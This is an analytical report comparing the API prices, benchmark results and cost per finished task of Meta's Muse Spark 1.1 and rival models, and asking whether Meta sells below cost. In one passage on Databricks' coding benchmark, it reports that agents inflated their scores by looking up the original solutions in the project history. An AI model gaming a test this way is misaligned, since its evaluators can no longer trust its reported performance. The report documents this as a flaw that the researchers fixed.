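Private contracts are the hardest part to account for. According to Anthropic's documentation, high-volume customers may negotiate discounts case by case, but the results are not public. If a large customer got 20% off Opus 4.8, the request would cost 80 cents, and Meta's list price would be 74% lower. With 50% off, the gap would be 58%. Meta may also offer large customers private terms, which would widen the gap again. A small developer paying the published rates can calculate the discount from the tables above, but a large company has to compare its own contract with what Meta offers it.

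## Comparable models and the cost of a finished task

Zuckerberg's figure applied to "comparable" models, and the size of Meta's discount depends on which models count as comparable. Meta chose one set of rivals for its launch benchmarks, but a testing firm can group models by overall score, and a buyer can group them by how well they do a particular job. The discount also depends on how many tokens each model uses to finish the job. On an independent index from Artificial Analysis, Muse Spark 1.1 cost 86% less per task than Claude Opus 4.8, which scored higher, but 24% more than GPT-5.6 Luna, which scored the same.

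### The rivals Meta chose

Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* compares the model with Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, all at their highest reasoning settings. Meta chose these rivals and the twelve benchmarks in the launch table. By The Decoder's count, Opus 4.8 led on five of the benchmarks, Muse Spark 1.1 on four and GPT-5.5 on three.

The four tests that Muse Spark led measure quite different things:

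- MCP Atlas sets 1,000 jobs that take several steps with software tools, and offers 220 tools in all.
- JobBench has 65 tasks from 35 white-collar occupations. Another AI model judges the results.
- Finance Agent v2 asks 927 questions of the sort an entry-level financial analyst would handle.
- Humanity's Last Exam consists of 2,500 very hard academic questions. Meta ran a version in which the model could also execute commands and browse the web.

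Outside organisations supplied Muse Spark's scores on the first three tests. Vals AI, a testing firm, ran Finance Agent v2. JobBench's creators, who include a doctoral student at the University of Washington according to ACTION's *JobBench rankings provided by Radha Poovendran*, a notice from a university research institute, ran their own test. The MCP Atlas score came from Scale AI. Wang founded the company, and Weiss reports that Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49% non-voting stake in it in 2025. Scale AI also ran SWE-Bench Pro, a coding test on which Muse Spark scored 61.5 against 69.2 for Opus 4.8, so its ties to Meta did not guarantee a flattering result.

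Meta's treatment of its rivals' scores looks reasonable. For coding and agentic tests, it used the other companies' published scores and ran its own tests only where none existed. On most other tests, it used the higher of the published score and its own measurement. Meta also acknowledges that other companies' models may not perform their best in its testing setup.

Some developers suspect that Meta gave the model more computing resources than usual on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. Osmani reports this suspicion in *Notes on Meta's Muse Spark 1.1* and calls it a community observation that nobody has audited. Meta's evaluation report lists limits of six processor cores and 8 gigabytes of memory, but doesn't say whether these are the standard limits. Part of the distrust dates from Llama 4, when critics accused Meta of manipulating test results and a Meta executive denied training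 on the test questions. These doubts don't affect the four tests that Muse Spark led.

### Adding the models Meta left out

Meta's table did not include Claude Fable 5 or any version of GPT-5.6. OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to the public on the day Muse Spark 1.1 came out, so Meta had little chance to test it. The omission of Fable 5 is harder to explain. Anthropic released it on June 9 and withdrew it for part of the month, but it was back on general sale by about the time Sonnet 5 launched on June 30. Leaving it out improved Muse Spark's ranking but also made the price gap look smaller, since Fable 5 costs twice as much as Opus 4.8.

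Meta's table left out Fable 5, which would have taken first place on JobBench, with 57.4% to Muse Spark's 54.7%, according to *Meta Sparks A Price War*. Muse Spark would have kept its lead on MCP Atlas, with 88.1% to Fable 5's 83.3%. Meta's choice of Google model also affected the comparison. The table omitted Gemini 3.5 Flash, which Vals AI (2026) ranked first on Finance Agent v2, with Muse Spark second.

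| Test | Muse Spark 1.1 | A model Meta left out |
|---|---|---|
| MCP Atlas | 88.1% | Gemini 3.5 Flash, 83.6% |
| JobBench | 54.7% | Claude Fable 5, 57.4% |
| Finance Agent v2 | 57.2% | Gemini 3.5 Flash, 57.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, run by Artificial Analysis | 45% | Claude Fable 5, about 53% |

Meta reported 62.1% on Humanity's Last Exam (the last row), well above the 45% that Artificial Analysis measured, probably because Meta's figure comes from the version with tools. On the Artificial Analysis run, Muse Spark was a point behind Opus 4.8 and about eight points behind Fable 5, whose score comes from Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026). It is unclear whether Fable 5 would also have led with tools.

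Muse Spark still clearly leads on only one of the four benchmarks, MCP Atlas. The gap on Finance Agent v2 is too small to mean much, at about six questions out of 927. The models are still comparable where Muse Spark has lost first place, since a buyer might well accept a score three points lower on JobBench for a tenth of the price per token.

### Models with the same overall score

A general index combines many tests in fixed proportions, so the seller doesn't choose which results to show. In the version of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index used in July, the largest share, 20%, goes to GDPval-AA, in which models produce documents, spreadsheets and slides like those professionals make at work (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Terminal-Bench counts for 16%, a test of banking customer service for 14% and Humanity's Last Exam for 12%. Tests of science, factual knowledge, long documents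 and scientific programming make up the rest.

Muse Spark 1.1 scored 51, eight points more than the first Muse Spark scored three months earlier. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) describes it as effectively tied with GPT-5.6 Luna, GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.4, an older OpenAI model. Sonnet 5 scored 53, Grok 4.5 scored 54 and Opus 4.8 scored 56. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 led with 59 and 60. Meta gave Artificial Analysis access before the launch, but the firm made the measurements itself.

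By this standard, the two main rivals in Meta's table were in a higher tier than its model. Opus 4.8 scored 56 and GPT-5.5 scored 55, compared with 51 for Muse Spark. Each model was tested at its top reasoning setting, so a developer who runs Muse Spark at "low" to save money should expect a lower score.

Two models can have the same index score but different strengths. Muse Spark came third of all the models tested on SciCode, a scientific programming test, behind Fable 5 and a preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro. It did much worse on GDPval-AA, where judges compare two pieces of work without knowing which model made them, and the results are converted to Elo ratings, as used in chess. Muse Spark had a rating of 1,376, while Opus 4.8 had 1,638 in June. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means judges would prefer Opus's work roughly four times out of five. The two models are only five points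 apart on the index, but that understates the difference for a company that wants reports and slide decks.

The model became more reliable on facts because it attempted fewer questions, which the total score doesn't show. On the knowledge test, its rate of wrong answers when it should have declined to answer fell from 73% to 38%, while its accuracy slipped from 45% to 41%. The change is still useful to a buyer, because an admission of ignorance is easier to deal with than a confident mistake.

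Artificial Analysis has since rebuilt the index around a largely new set of tests, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, so a score of 51 from July can't be compared with one published in December.

### Blind votes, office work and coding agents

Ordinary users saw the smallest differences between models. Arena's text leaderboard ranks models by the votes of people who enter a question, read answers from two unnamed models and choose the better one. *Meta Sparks A Price War* reports a rating of 1,490 for Muse Spark 1.1, which put it in sixth place, behind Fable 5 and four versions of Opus and just ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. Fable 5 led with 1,505, and a gap of 15 points means that voters would choose its answer over Muse Spark's about 52% of the time. For everyday questions to a chat assistant, there is a strong case that Muse Spark is comparable with any model on sale.

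Vals AI tests models on professional work, and its main index weights each kind of work by its sector's share of the American economy. The change log in Vals AI's *Vals Index* (2026) indicates that the index covered finance and coding in July. Muse Spark scored 54.75% and GPT-5.5 scored 57.41%. Vals AI ranked Muse Spark 14th in its launch-day note, while The Decoder ranked it fourth, possibly because The Decoder counted only the best model from each company, as one of Vals AI's charts does. Muse Spark also came first on three specialist tests, on medical notes, tax questions and legal work. Its winning score on the legal test was only 20%, so a law firm would have to check any of the models' work on such tasks before relying on it.

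Muse Spark did less well in coding agents, the market Zuckerberg said he was aiming at. A coding agent combines a model with a harness, the program that gives the model files, tools and instructions. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* explains that the index tests the two together. In July, the index averaged scores from long programming jobs, command-line tasks and questions about how existing software works.

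| Model | Harness | Coding Agent Index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex (OpenAI) | 80 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Codex (OpenAI) | 77 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Claude Code (Anthropic) | 77 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok Build (SpaceXAI) | 76 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Codex (OpenAI) | 75 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | OpenCode (independent) | 69 |

Muse Spark's score comes from Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026), and Luna's from its *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026). Luna tied with Muse Spark on the general index but scored six points higher as a coding agent. Some of that gap may come from the harness, because OpenAI built Codex for its own models and Muse Spark ran in a general-purpose program. *Meta Sparks A Price War* has the two almost level, at 71.3 and 71.4. Artificial Analysis revised its scoring in July, which might explain the discrepancy between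 the sources. The article might also have used the firm's separate Coding Index, on which Muse Spark scored 71.

Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks* warns that a higher score does not make an agent the best choice for every kind of work. The results above support this. Muse Spark is close to the top for chat and for using software tools, a few points behind GPT-5.5 in finance and coding combined, and clearly behind as a coding agent.

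### What a task costs

The bills worked out earlier all follow one formula:

Cost per task = (uncached input tokens × input price) + (cached tokens × cached price) + (output tokens × output price)

Searches and storing text in the cache cost extra. Artificial Analysis calculates the average cost per task by dividing the cost of running a model through the whole index by the number of tasks. The table combines figures that the firm published between June 30 and July 24.

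| Model | Index score | Cost per task | Muse Spark 1.1 costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 51 | $0.21 | 24% more |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 51 | $0.26 | – |
| Grok 4.5 | 54 | $0.31 | 16% less |
| GLM-5.2 | 51 | $0.32 | 19% less |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 55 | $0.55 | 53% less |
| GPT-5.4 | 51 | $0.89 | 71% less |
| GPT-5.5 | 55 | $0.99 | 74% less |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | $1.04 | 75% less |
| Claude Sonnet 5 at $2 and $10 | 53 | $1.53 | 83% less |
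| Claude Opus 4.8 | 56 | $1.80 | 86% less |
| Claude Sonnet 5 at $3 and $15 | 53 | $2.29 | 89% less |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60 | $2.75 | 91% less |

A few of these figures moved during the summer. GLM-5.2 cost $0.37 per task on July 10 and $0.32 a week later.

Comparisons with the OpenAI and Anthropic models in Meta's own table support Zuckerberg's "about a quarter". Muse Spark cost 74% less per task than GPT-5.5 and 86% less than Opus 4.8. It cost exactly a quarter as much as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's best model at the time. But all of these models scored higher than Muse Spark, so part of the saving comes from buying a weaker model.

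If "comparable" means equal on this index, Zuckerberg's claim was roughly right about Anthropic and wrong about OpenAI. OpenAI's Luna matched Muse Spark's 51 points and cost five cents less per task. A customer could still save 71% by moving from GPT-5.4 to Muse Spark, but could save slightly more by staying with OpenAI and moving to Luna. Anthropic had no current model at 51 points. Its nearest, Sonnet 5, scored two points higher, and Muse Spark cost 83% less than Sonnet 5.

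The comparison with Anthropic probably favors Meta somewhat, because the figures for Claude come from its maximum effort setting. Artificial Analysis found that Sonnet 5 took about six times as many turns at maximum effort as at low effort on its office-work test. A buyer satisfied with 51 points could run Sonnet or Opus at a slightly lower effort setting and pay less than the table shows.

Luna cost less in total than Muse Spark even though it produced more output over the whole index, 125 million tokens compared with 94 million. At list prices, that output cost $750 for Luna and $400 for Muse Spark. Muse Spark's input must therefore have cost more than Luna's, either because it used more input tokens or because less of its input was cached. Coverage of the launch often described Muse Spark as efficient with tokens. That is true of its output, which was the lowest among the four models at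 51, but developers running agents also pay for input.

### How many extra tokens the discount allows

A cheaper model can use more tokens than its rival and still cost less, up to a point. On the earlier sample request, with 100,000 input tokens and 20,000 output tokens, Opus 4.8 costs $1.00 and Muse Spark costs 21 cents. Dividing one by the other gives the break-even point:

$1.00 ÷ $0.21 = 4.8

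Muse Spark costs the same as Opus if it uses 4.8 times as many input and output tokens, and less below that ratio. If it uses the same input but reasons for longer, the input costs 12.5 cents, and it could produce about 206,000 output tokens, more than ten times as many as Opus, before the total reached a dollar.

The margin is much thinner against cheaper rivals:

| Rival | Rival's bill for the request | Muse Spark breaks even at |
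|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $1.10 | 5.2 times the tokens |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $1.00 | 4.8 times |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $0.55 | 2.6 times |
| Claude Sonnet 5 at $2 and $10 | $0.40 | 1.9 times |
| Grok 4.5 | $0.32 | 1.5 times |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.22 | 1.05 times |

On the index, Opus 4.8 cost 6.9 times as much per task as Muse Spark, although its output tokens cost only 5.9 times as much and its input tokens four times as much. Token prices alone can't explain that difference, so Muse Spark must also have used fewer tokens or read more of them from the cache. Sol costs 5.2 times as much as Muse Spark on the sample request but only four times as much per index task, which suggests that Sol used fewer tokens than Muse Spark on the index.

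### When cheap tokens make expensive tasks

Anthropic's cheaper model, Sonnet 5, is a much weaker alternative to Muse Spark than its token price suggests. At its introductory price, it costs 60% less than Opus 4.8 on the sample request, which is most of the saving Meta offers. On the index, however, it used so many more tokens than Opus that it cost only 15% less per task. At the $3 and $15 that Anthropic had planned to charge from September, it would have cost more than Opus.

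The Decoder's *Claude Sonnet 5 continues Anthropic's pattern of hiding price increases* criticizes Anthropic for keeping the previous Sonnet's standard token price while the cost of an average index task roughly doubled. "Hiding" is a strong word, since the new model also scored six points higher and customers can lower the effort setting. But a buyer who had budgeted by token price would have spent more than expected. The same thing later happened with Meta's models. Muse Spark 1.3 had the same token prices as version 1.1 but cost more per index task, at $0.55 according to Artificial Analysis (2026).

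Microsoft's *Not all model upgrades are upgrades* (2026) compares Sonnet 4.6 with Sonnet 5 in everyday use, on 150 agent tasks, some in software design and some in upgrading existing projects. Sonnet 5's tokens cost 33% less at the time, but that discount disappears once the model uses one and a half times as many tokens. The article opens with an agent that uses 12 times as many tokens on the same task and produces worse output. An increase of that size would also cancel Meta's discount against Opus.

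The most detailed evidence comes from Databricks, a data and AI software company that tested coding agents on its own programs. The Decoder cited this work in its report on the Muse Spark launch as a reason to be careful with token prices. *Benchmarking Coding Agents on Databricks' Multi-Million Line Codebase*, by Gaba, Mathur and colleagues, describes a test built from code changes that Databricks engineers had recently written by hand. The researchers turned each change into a written request, removed the solution and held back its tests. An agent then had to make the change, and passed only if its code passed the hidden tests. Some scores in early runs looked suspiciously high. The researchers found that agents could look up the original solution in the project's history, so they cut off access to it.

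| Model | Share of tasks passed | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87% | $1.94 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 81% | $2.09 |
| GLM 5.2 | Statistically tied with Opus 4.8 | $1.28 |

Sonnet 5 used 1.9 times as many tokens as Opus, so it cost more per task despite its lower price per token. Gaba and colleagues describe Sonnet as about 1.7 times cheaper per token, which matches the standard price of $3 and $15. But at the introductory price, which Anthropic later made permanent, the same tokens would cost about $1.39 per task, or 28% less than Opus. That saving is still much smaller than the list prices suggest.

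Databricks did not test Muse Spark, so its result for GLM 5.2 is the closest available guide. GLM's list prices are 15 cents above Meta's for both input and output. They are 72% below Opus's for input and 82% below for output, but GLM saved only 34% on Databricks' tasks. On the Artificial Analysis index, GLM cost 82% less per task than Opus, so savings on a general index may not carry over to a large, real codebase. Muse Spark would probably save more than GLM, because it used a third fewer output tokens on the index, but a company with a similar codebase still can't count on saving 86%.

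The harness can matter as much as the model. Databricks ran Opus 4.8 at the same effort in Claude Code and in a simpler harness called Pi, according to The Decoder's *Databricks makes Chinese open source model GLM 5.2 its default coding engine*. Pi sent the model about a third as much text on each turn, and each task cost less than half as much. The pass rate was 85% with Pi and 87% with Claude Code. A developer paying for Opus could therefore halve the bill without changing supplier, although switching harness might also reduce the bill for Muse Spark.

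### Failed attempts and waiting time

These averages measure the cost per attempt, whether or not the attempt succeeds. An agent that fails has to try again or leave the job to a person. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, it needs 1 ÷ *p* attempts on average. A model that succeeds three times out of four therefore needs 1.33 attempts, and its cost per finished task is a third higher than its cost per attempt.

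Retries alone would rarely cancel Meta's discount. In *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price*, an analyst's note from the financial data company PitchBook, Rolfes (2026) uses the example of a request with 60,000 input tokens and 12,000 output tokens. It costs 60 cents on Opus 4.8 and about 13 cents on Muse Spark. Opus would have to succeed nearly five times as often to have a lower token cost per finished task, and no gap in success rates between leading models is that large.

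Rolfes argues that the more important cost is the time people spend dealing with failures. The note puts this at $17 for each failed attempt, or about ten minutes of an employee's time. With *F* for the cost of a failure, the formula becomes:

Cost per finished task = (cost per attempt + *F* × (1 − *p*)) ÷ *p*

The note then assumes that Opus succeeds 90% of the time and Muse Spark 75%. On those assumptions, a finished task costs $2.56 with Opus and $5.83 with Muse Spark, more than twice as much, even though Muse Spark's tokens are cheaper.

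The arithmetic is right, but Rolfes chose the success rates and did not measure them. A gap of 15 points is larger than most of the test results support. The SWE-Bench Pro scores in Meta's table, 69.2 for Opus and 61.5 for Muse Spark, give a more realistic example for coding:

| Cost per finished task | Opus 4.8 | Muse Spark 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rolfes's success rates, tokens only | $0.67 | $0.17 |
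| Rolfes's success rates, $17 per failure | $2.56 | $5.83 |
| SWE-Bench Pro success rates, tokens only | $0.87 | $0.20 |
| SWE-Bench Pro success rates, $17 per failure | $8.43 | $10.85 |

With the measured rates, Muse Spark is 29% more expensive than Opus when each failure costs $17. The two models break even when a failure costs $3.66, or about two minutes of an employee's time at Rolfes's rate. These figures are rough because Anthropic reported its own score for Opus while Scale AI tested Muse Spark, and OpenAI disputes whether SWE-Bench Pro is a valid test. The formula also treats each retry as independent, but a model that misunderstands a task once will often misunderstand it again.

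The result could easily be the opposite. Muse Spark scored 54.7% on JobBench, compared with 48.4% for Opus 4.8, so it may be both cheaper and more reliable for similar office tasks. Failures also cost very little when software can detect them. For example, if an agent's code has to pass automatic tests, the program can run the agent again without involving anyone. Rolfes accepts that failures cost almost nothing in drafting or internal search, but can cost hundreds of dollars when a wrong answer reaches a customer or a regulator.

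Speed affects the cost in much the same way. Muse Spark costs 79 cents less than Opus on the sample request. At $17 for ten minutes, that pays for 28 seconds of an employee's time, so the saving is gone if someone has to wait half a minute longer for Muse Spark to finish.

Muse Spark averaged just under 14 minutes per test on the Vals index, roughly two to four times faster than the top three models. But *Meta Sparks A Price War* reports that as a coding agent it took longer per task than others, and puts its cost at about $1.40 per coding task. The extra time doesn't matter for work that runs overnight.

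A buyer can settle most of these questions only by testing the models on its own work. The software company Box did this before the launch. Yashodha Bhavnani, Box's vice-president for AI products, called Muse Spark "competitive with today's leading frontier models" on Box's set of business tasks. The statement includes no scores or costs, and Meta, which published it, had an interest in choosing a favourable one.

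Meta gives new accounts $20 of free credit, which would pay for about 14 coding tasks at $1.40 each. That is enough to test whether the model works at all with a company's software, but detecting a gap like the one on SWE-Bench Pro would take several hundred tasks on each model.

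## Whether Meta sells below cost

Meta does not appear to have published what it spends to run Muse Spark 1.1. The best evidence on whether $1.25 and $4.25 cover that cost is that other companies run a later version of the model and charge the same prices. This suggests that Meta's standard price probably covers the cost of answering requests, though API sales are far too small to pay for the data centres. The much cheaper contributor tier almost certainly loses money, unless the data Meta receives makes up the difference.

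### Three ways to charge less

A seller's margin is the share of the price left after costs. Suppose a rival charges $1.00 for a request that costs 30 cents to answer, a margin of 70%. A competitor could undercut that price in three ways:

- Thin margin: it also spends 30 cents, charges 33 cents and keeps 3.
- Cheaper supply: it spends 15 cents, charges 21 cents and keeps 6.
- Subsidy: it spends 30 cents, charges 21 cents and covers the missing 9 cents from other income.

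Rolfes, the PitchBook analyst, concedes that better economics and a subsidy are "indistinguishable" on a price sheet. A low price can also have more than one cause. For example, a company can run a cheaper model and also accept a thin margin on it.

Whether Meta sells below cost affects how long anyone planning to build on the model can expect the low price to last. A company with lower costs can keep its price down for years, but a subsidized price lasts only while the company is willing to take the losses.

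### Which costs to count

Whether a price is "below cost" depends on which costs are included. If a server has spare capacity, answering another request adds little cost beyond electricity. But the server also costs money, and its cost per request falls as it handles more requests. Rolfes explains that a provider processes many requests together, so that one expensive read of the model's weights serves all of them.

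Suppose a server costs $30 an hour. If it answers 300 requests an hour like the earlier example, each costs Meta 10 cents, and Meta makes money charging 21 cents. If it answers only 100, each costs 30 cents, and Meta loses money at the same price.

Long contracts for computing power increase this risk. Kahn (2026) warns in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's cloud commitments could reduce its margins if demand slows, because its customers can leave at any time. An S-1 is the document an American company files before selling shares to the public, and Anthropic's became available in October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) puts the commitments at roughly $800 billion in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Meta is less exposed than Anthropic because it can move idle processors to advertising or its own assistant.

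The cost of training doesn't grow when another developer signs up. Meta would have trained Muse Spark even without API customers, because its own products use the model. The extra cost of offering the API is therefore mainly the computing power customers use, along with staff and support.

The API's sales would fall far short of its costs if those included a full share of Meta's other costs. Its third-quarter sales, probably well below $100 million, are tiny next to Meta's spending on data centres. That doesn't show that Meta loses money on each request.

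### The case for a subsidy

The argument that Meta subsidises its API has three premises: that the price is below cost, that Meta's advertising profits can absorb the losses, and that Meta wants to take customers from rivals that depend on API income. The Information made this argument on launch day, citing the price gap and Zuckerberg's promise of "very aggressive and attractive" pricing. It described Meta's "apparent intention to spend a fortune subsidizing usage" to gain market share. The Decoder added that Meta earns more than $60 billion a year in profit and can use an API to bring customers to its other products without making money on it soon.

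Meta can afford to sell the API below cost. Veiga reports third-quarter revenue of $64.6 billion and expenses of $51.6 billion, which leaves an operating profit of $13.0 billion, even after a $9.9 billion charge for a legal settlement over teenagers' use of social media. Rolfes gives the most pessimistic estimate available, that Meta loses 65 cents for every dollar it charges for output. If Meta lost that much on all its API revenue, the quarter's loss would still be under $65 million, or 0.5% of operating profit.

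However, the loss would grow as Meta sold more. Anthropic's revenue in the same quarter was $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz. If Meta took over all of that business at 25% of the price, it would collect $4.2 billion and, at Rolfes's rate, lose $2.7 billion a quarter. Meta could afford that too, but it would take about a fifth of its third-quarter operating profit.

The evidence that the price is below cost is much weaker. Rolfes estimates that a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable on the market, costs $6 to $8 per million output tokens to serve. The margins follow from the middle of that range:

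- Muse Spark 1.1: 1 − 7 ÷ 4.25 = −65%
- Claude Opus 4.8: 1 − 7 ÷ 25 = 72%
- GPT-5.6 Sol: 1 − 7 ÷ 30 = 77%

The calculation uses the same $7 cost for every model, although models differ in size and therefore in what they cost to run. The result is implausible for OpenAI's small model, Luna. After OpenAI's 80% price cut on July 30, Luna's output price was $1.20, so the estimate implies that OpenAI was spending nearly six times what it charged.

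The calculation also leaves out what customers pay for input. Meta collects 21 cents on the earlier request, which has 100,000 input tokens and 20,000 output tokens. At $7 per million tokens, writing the output costs 14 cents, which leaves 7 cents for reading the input. Meta therefore loses money on the request only if reading costs more than 70 cents per million tokens. Rolfes doesn't estimate that cost but describes reading as cheap compared with writing. The assumptions that produce a margin of −65% on output could therefore produce a small profit on the whole request.

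Greater efficiency could explain Meta's lower price, though Rolfes also argues that a fourfold cut is too large because each generation of technology lowers serving costs only two- to threefold. The fourfold gap is between Meta's price and its rivals' prices, which include a profit. By Rolfes's own figures, Anthropic could cut the Opus output price from $25 to $7 without losing money or becoming more efficient. To break even at $4.25, Meta would need costs 39% lower than Rolfes assumes, and a twofold improvement would lower them by 50%.

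Meta's aims are harder to establish. Like any new competitor, it wants to win customers from OpenAI and Anthropic, but selling below cost is a poor way to keep them, since they could easily switch back if Meta raised the price.

Rolfes suggests that Meta doesn't need to raise the price. On this view, AI models complement Meta's main business, so cheaper models make that business more valuable, as cheap petrol helps to sell cars. This is plausible for a shop that uses a model to answer customers on WhatsApp and then buys more advertising. It is less convincing for coding agents, the market Zuckerberg was aiming at, because cheaper programming does little to sell advertisements on Instagram.

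The price of Meta's strongest model is also evidence against a general policy of selling at a loss. Muse Wonder, which Zuckerberg called the company's first frontier model, cost $4 for input and $20 for output in October, according to *Muse Spark Open API Pricing & Speed*. That is only 20% less than Anthropic charged for Opus 4.8 in July. If Meta mainly wanted to deprive its rivals of income, their most expensive models would be the obvious ones to undercut.

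Contrary to The Decoder's suggestion in July, the two rivals do not both depend on API income to survive. *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026) reports from the prospectus that Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the June quarter. Most of its $80.7 billion net loss for the first half of the year came from accounting adjustments to the value of convertible financing, which used no cash. The Decoder described both companies as burning through billions, which fits OpenAI better, since Rolfes puts its operating loss at about $14 billion over a year.

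### How high rivals' margins are

Zuckerberg replied that other labs were overcharging. *Meta Sparks A Price War* quotes him as saying that their pricing "is very extreme and has very high margins". In 杨's account of the same interview, Zuckerberg also thought it entirely possible to offer the most advanced intelligence at a lower cost. Wang told Heath that Meta saw the API as a real business, and called its price "one of the most attractive pricing levels in the market". Both men had a commercial interest in the API, and neither gave a figure for Meta's costs.

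Zuckerberg's claim about margins is partly testable because Anthropic has since disclosed its finances in a filing. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of supplying customers, normally excluding the cost of training new models. Benedict Evans (2026), a technology analyst, wrote before the filing that "inference itself has positive gross margins". Inference means running a trained model to answer requests. Evans added that the industry was still far from settling its pricing and margins.

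Estimates of Anthropic's margin vary widely. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026), written before the prospectus became public, estimated a gross margin of about 44% for the June quarter from data on computing. Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, written after the filing, gave a figure almost twice as high.

The prospectus helps explain the gap. Lorica calculates that Anthropic earned $2.08 in the June quarter for every dollar it spent on computing and infrastructure, up from about 40 cents in early 2025. That spending, which includes training, came to 48% of revenue, so 52% would have remained even if Anthropic had spent all of it on answering customers. PitchBook's 44% therefore looks too low, unless there are large costs outside computing. An 85% margin is possible if it counts only the cost of answering customers. In that case, answering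 customers would have taken about a third of the computing spending, and training and research most of the rest.

The ratio fell the next quarter to $1.72 of revenue for each dollar of computing, according to the research firm Sacra. Sacra reports that Anthropic blamed the decline mainly on $5 billion of expensive short-term computing. By the same calculation, at least 42% of revenue remained after all computing costs. Sacra warns that the ratio doesn't show gross margin, because it combines the cost of serving models with other spending.

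The earlier request costs $1.00 on Opus 4.8 and 21 cents on Muse Spark 1.1, a 79% discount. If the two models cost the same to serve, Meta breaks even when Anthropic's margin on Opus is also 79%. If Muse Spark costs half as much to serve, Meta breaks even when Anthropic's margin is 58%.

| Anthropic's assumed margin on Opus 4.8 | Cost of serving the request on Opus | Meta's result if Muse Spark costs the same to serve | Meta's result if it costs half as much |
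|---|---|---|---|
| 85% (Palazzolo) | 15 cents | Gains 6 cents | Gains 13.5 cents |
| 72% (Rolfes) | 28 cents | Loses 7 cents | Gains 7 cents |
| 52% (all computing, June quarter) | 48 cents | Loses 27 cents | Loses 3 cents |
| 44% (PitchBook) | 56 cents | Loses 35 cents | Loses 7 cents |

Only the 72% is an estimate for Opus. The other figures cover all of Anthropic, including subscribers who pay a flat monthly fee and large customers with negotiated discounts. Anthropic's margin on an API request at list price is therefore probably higher than its average, which helps Zuckerberg's case. The 52% is also deliberately conservative, since it includes training in the cost of answering customers.

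Zuckerberg's claim therefore looks right about Anthropic, at least for the cost of serving. There is much less evidence about OpenAI. Rolfes's estimate of 77% for Sol rests on the same assumed $7 as the other estimates, and OpenAI's 80% cut to Luna's price only suggests a high margin on that model.

### Why Meta's costs may be lower

Meta may pay less for computing because it builds its own data centres. A company that rents servers also pays for the owner's profit. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* finds that about 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue went to Microsoft, which is both a supplier and an investor. Renting can get expensive when demand exceeds a company's plans, as it did with Anthropic's $5 billion of short-term computing.

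Cheap capacity still has value because Meta could rent it out. Suppose a server costs Meta $20 an hour and could be rented out for $35. An API that earns $25 an hour on that server covers the server's cost but leaves Meta $10 an hour worse off than renting would. By that stricter standard, the API might be a poor use of the server without being a subsidy in the ordinary sense.

The model's design also affects how much it costs to run. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open-Weight Model to Date* (2026) says a later version has 816 billion parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights. It uses only 42 billion of them, about 5%, for each token, which greatly reduces the calculation needed. The provider still needs enough memory for all 816 billion. Meta says two of Apple's most powerful desktop computers, with a terabyte of memory between them, can hold the model.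 Anthropic and OpenAI do not publish comparable sizes for their leading models, so outsiders can't tell how much of the price gap the design explains.

Better software has probably helped less. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), by Meta's engineers, reports that new code made individual operations up to 3.95 times faster. But those operations are only part of the work, and on one AMD chip the whole system's throughput rose only 3%.

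### What other companies charge to run the model

Muse Spark Open is the best test of Meta's price. According to PyTorch, its weights are those of version 1.2 with additional safety training. A day after the release, ModelIndex.ai listed five hosts at Meta's prices: Baseten, Fireworks, Modal, Nebius and Together. Four also matched Meta's cached rate of 15 cents, and the listing gave no cached rate for Nebius.

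These hosts did not pay to train the model, but they must pay for processors, electricity and staff, and they have no advertising business like Meta's to cover losses. If they can make money at these prices, Meta should be able to cover its serving costs too, since it operates on a larger scale and knows the model better. Cloudflare hosts GLM-5.2, a similarly capable model, for only slightly more than Meta's price, which also suggests that Meta can cover these costs.

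Still, five companies are unlikely to have identical costs, so the hosts probably copied Meta's price. They would have struggled to charge more while Meta was selling version 1.3, which shares the same base model, at $1.25 and $4.25. A host with higher costs might have accepted a small loss to offer a popular new model from the first day. Others may have been able to charge less but seen no need to. First-day prices are weak evidence for either possibility, and a host that was losing money would have had good reason to raise its price or drop the model later.

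Agreements with Meta could also have affected the prices. Meta named all five companies as launch partners, along with Groq and OpenRouter, but its announcement doesn't describe any payments. Meta says the licence has "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use the model free, which implies some users must pay or negotiate. Other open-weight models have similar rules. IntuitionLabs' *Open Weight AI Model Licenses* reports that Moonshot AI, the Chinese maker of Kimi K3, requires a separate agreement from companies that sell access to models and have revenue above $20 million over twelve months.

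Such agreements could make the hosts' prices stronger or weaker evidence of what the model costs to serve. If hosts pay Meta a share of their revenue, as some did for Llama, they keep less than $4.25, and serving the model must cost less than what they keep for them to make a profit. If Meta gives them credits, engineering help or guaranteed business, the list price might not cover their costs.

The listing also shows only public prices. Large customers may negotiate discounts, which would suggest that hosts' costs are below the list price, though a host short of customers might sell at a loss. Baseten and Nebius list a compressed version of the model that stores each parameter in four bits instead of the usual eight or sixteen, so it needs less memory and should be cheaper to run. Meta could use the same method, but the version it serves may not cost the same to run as the hosts' version.

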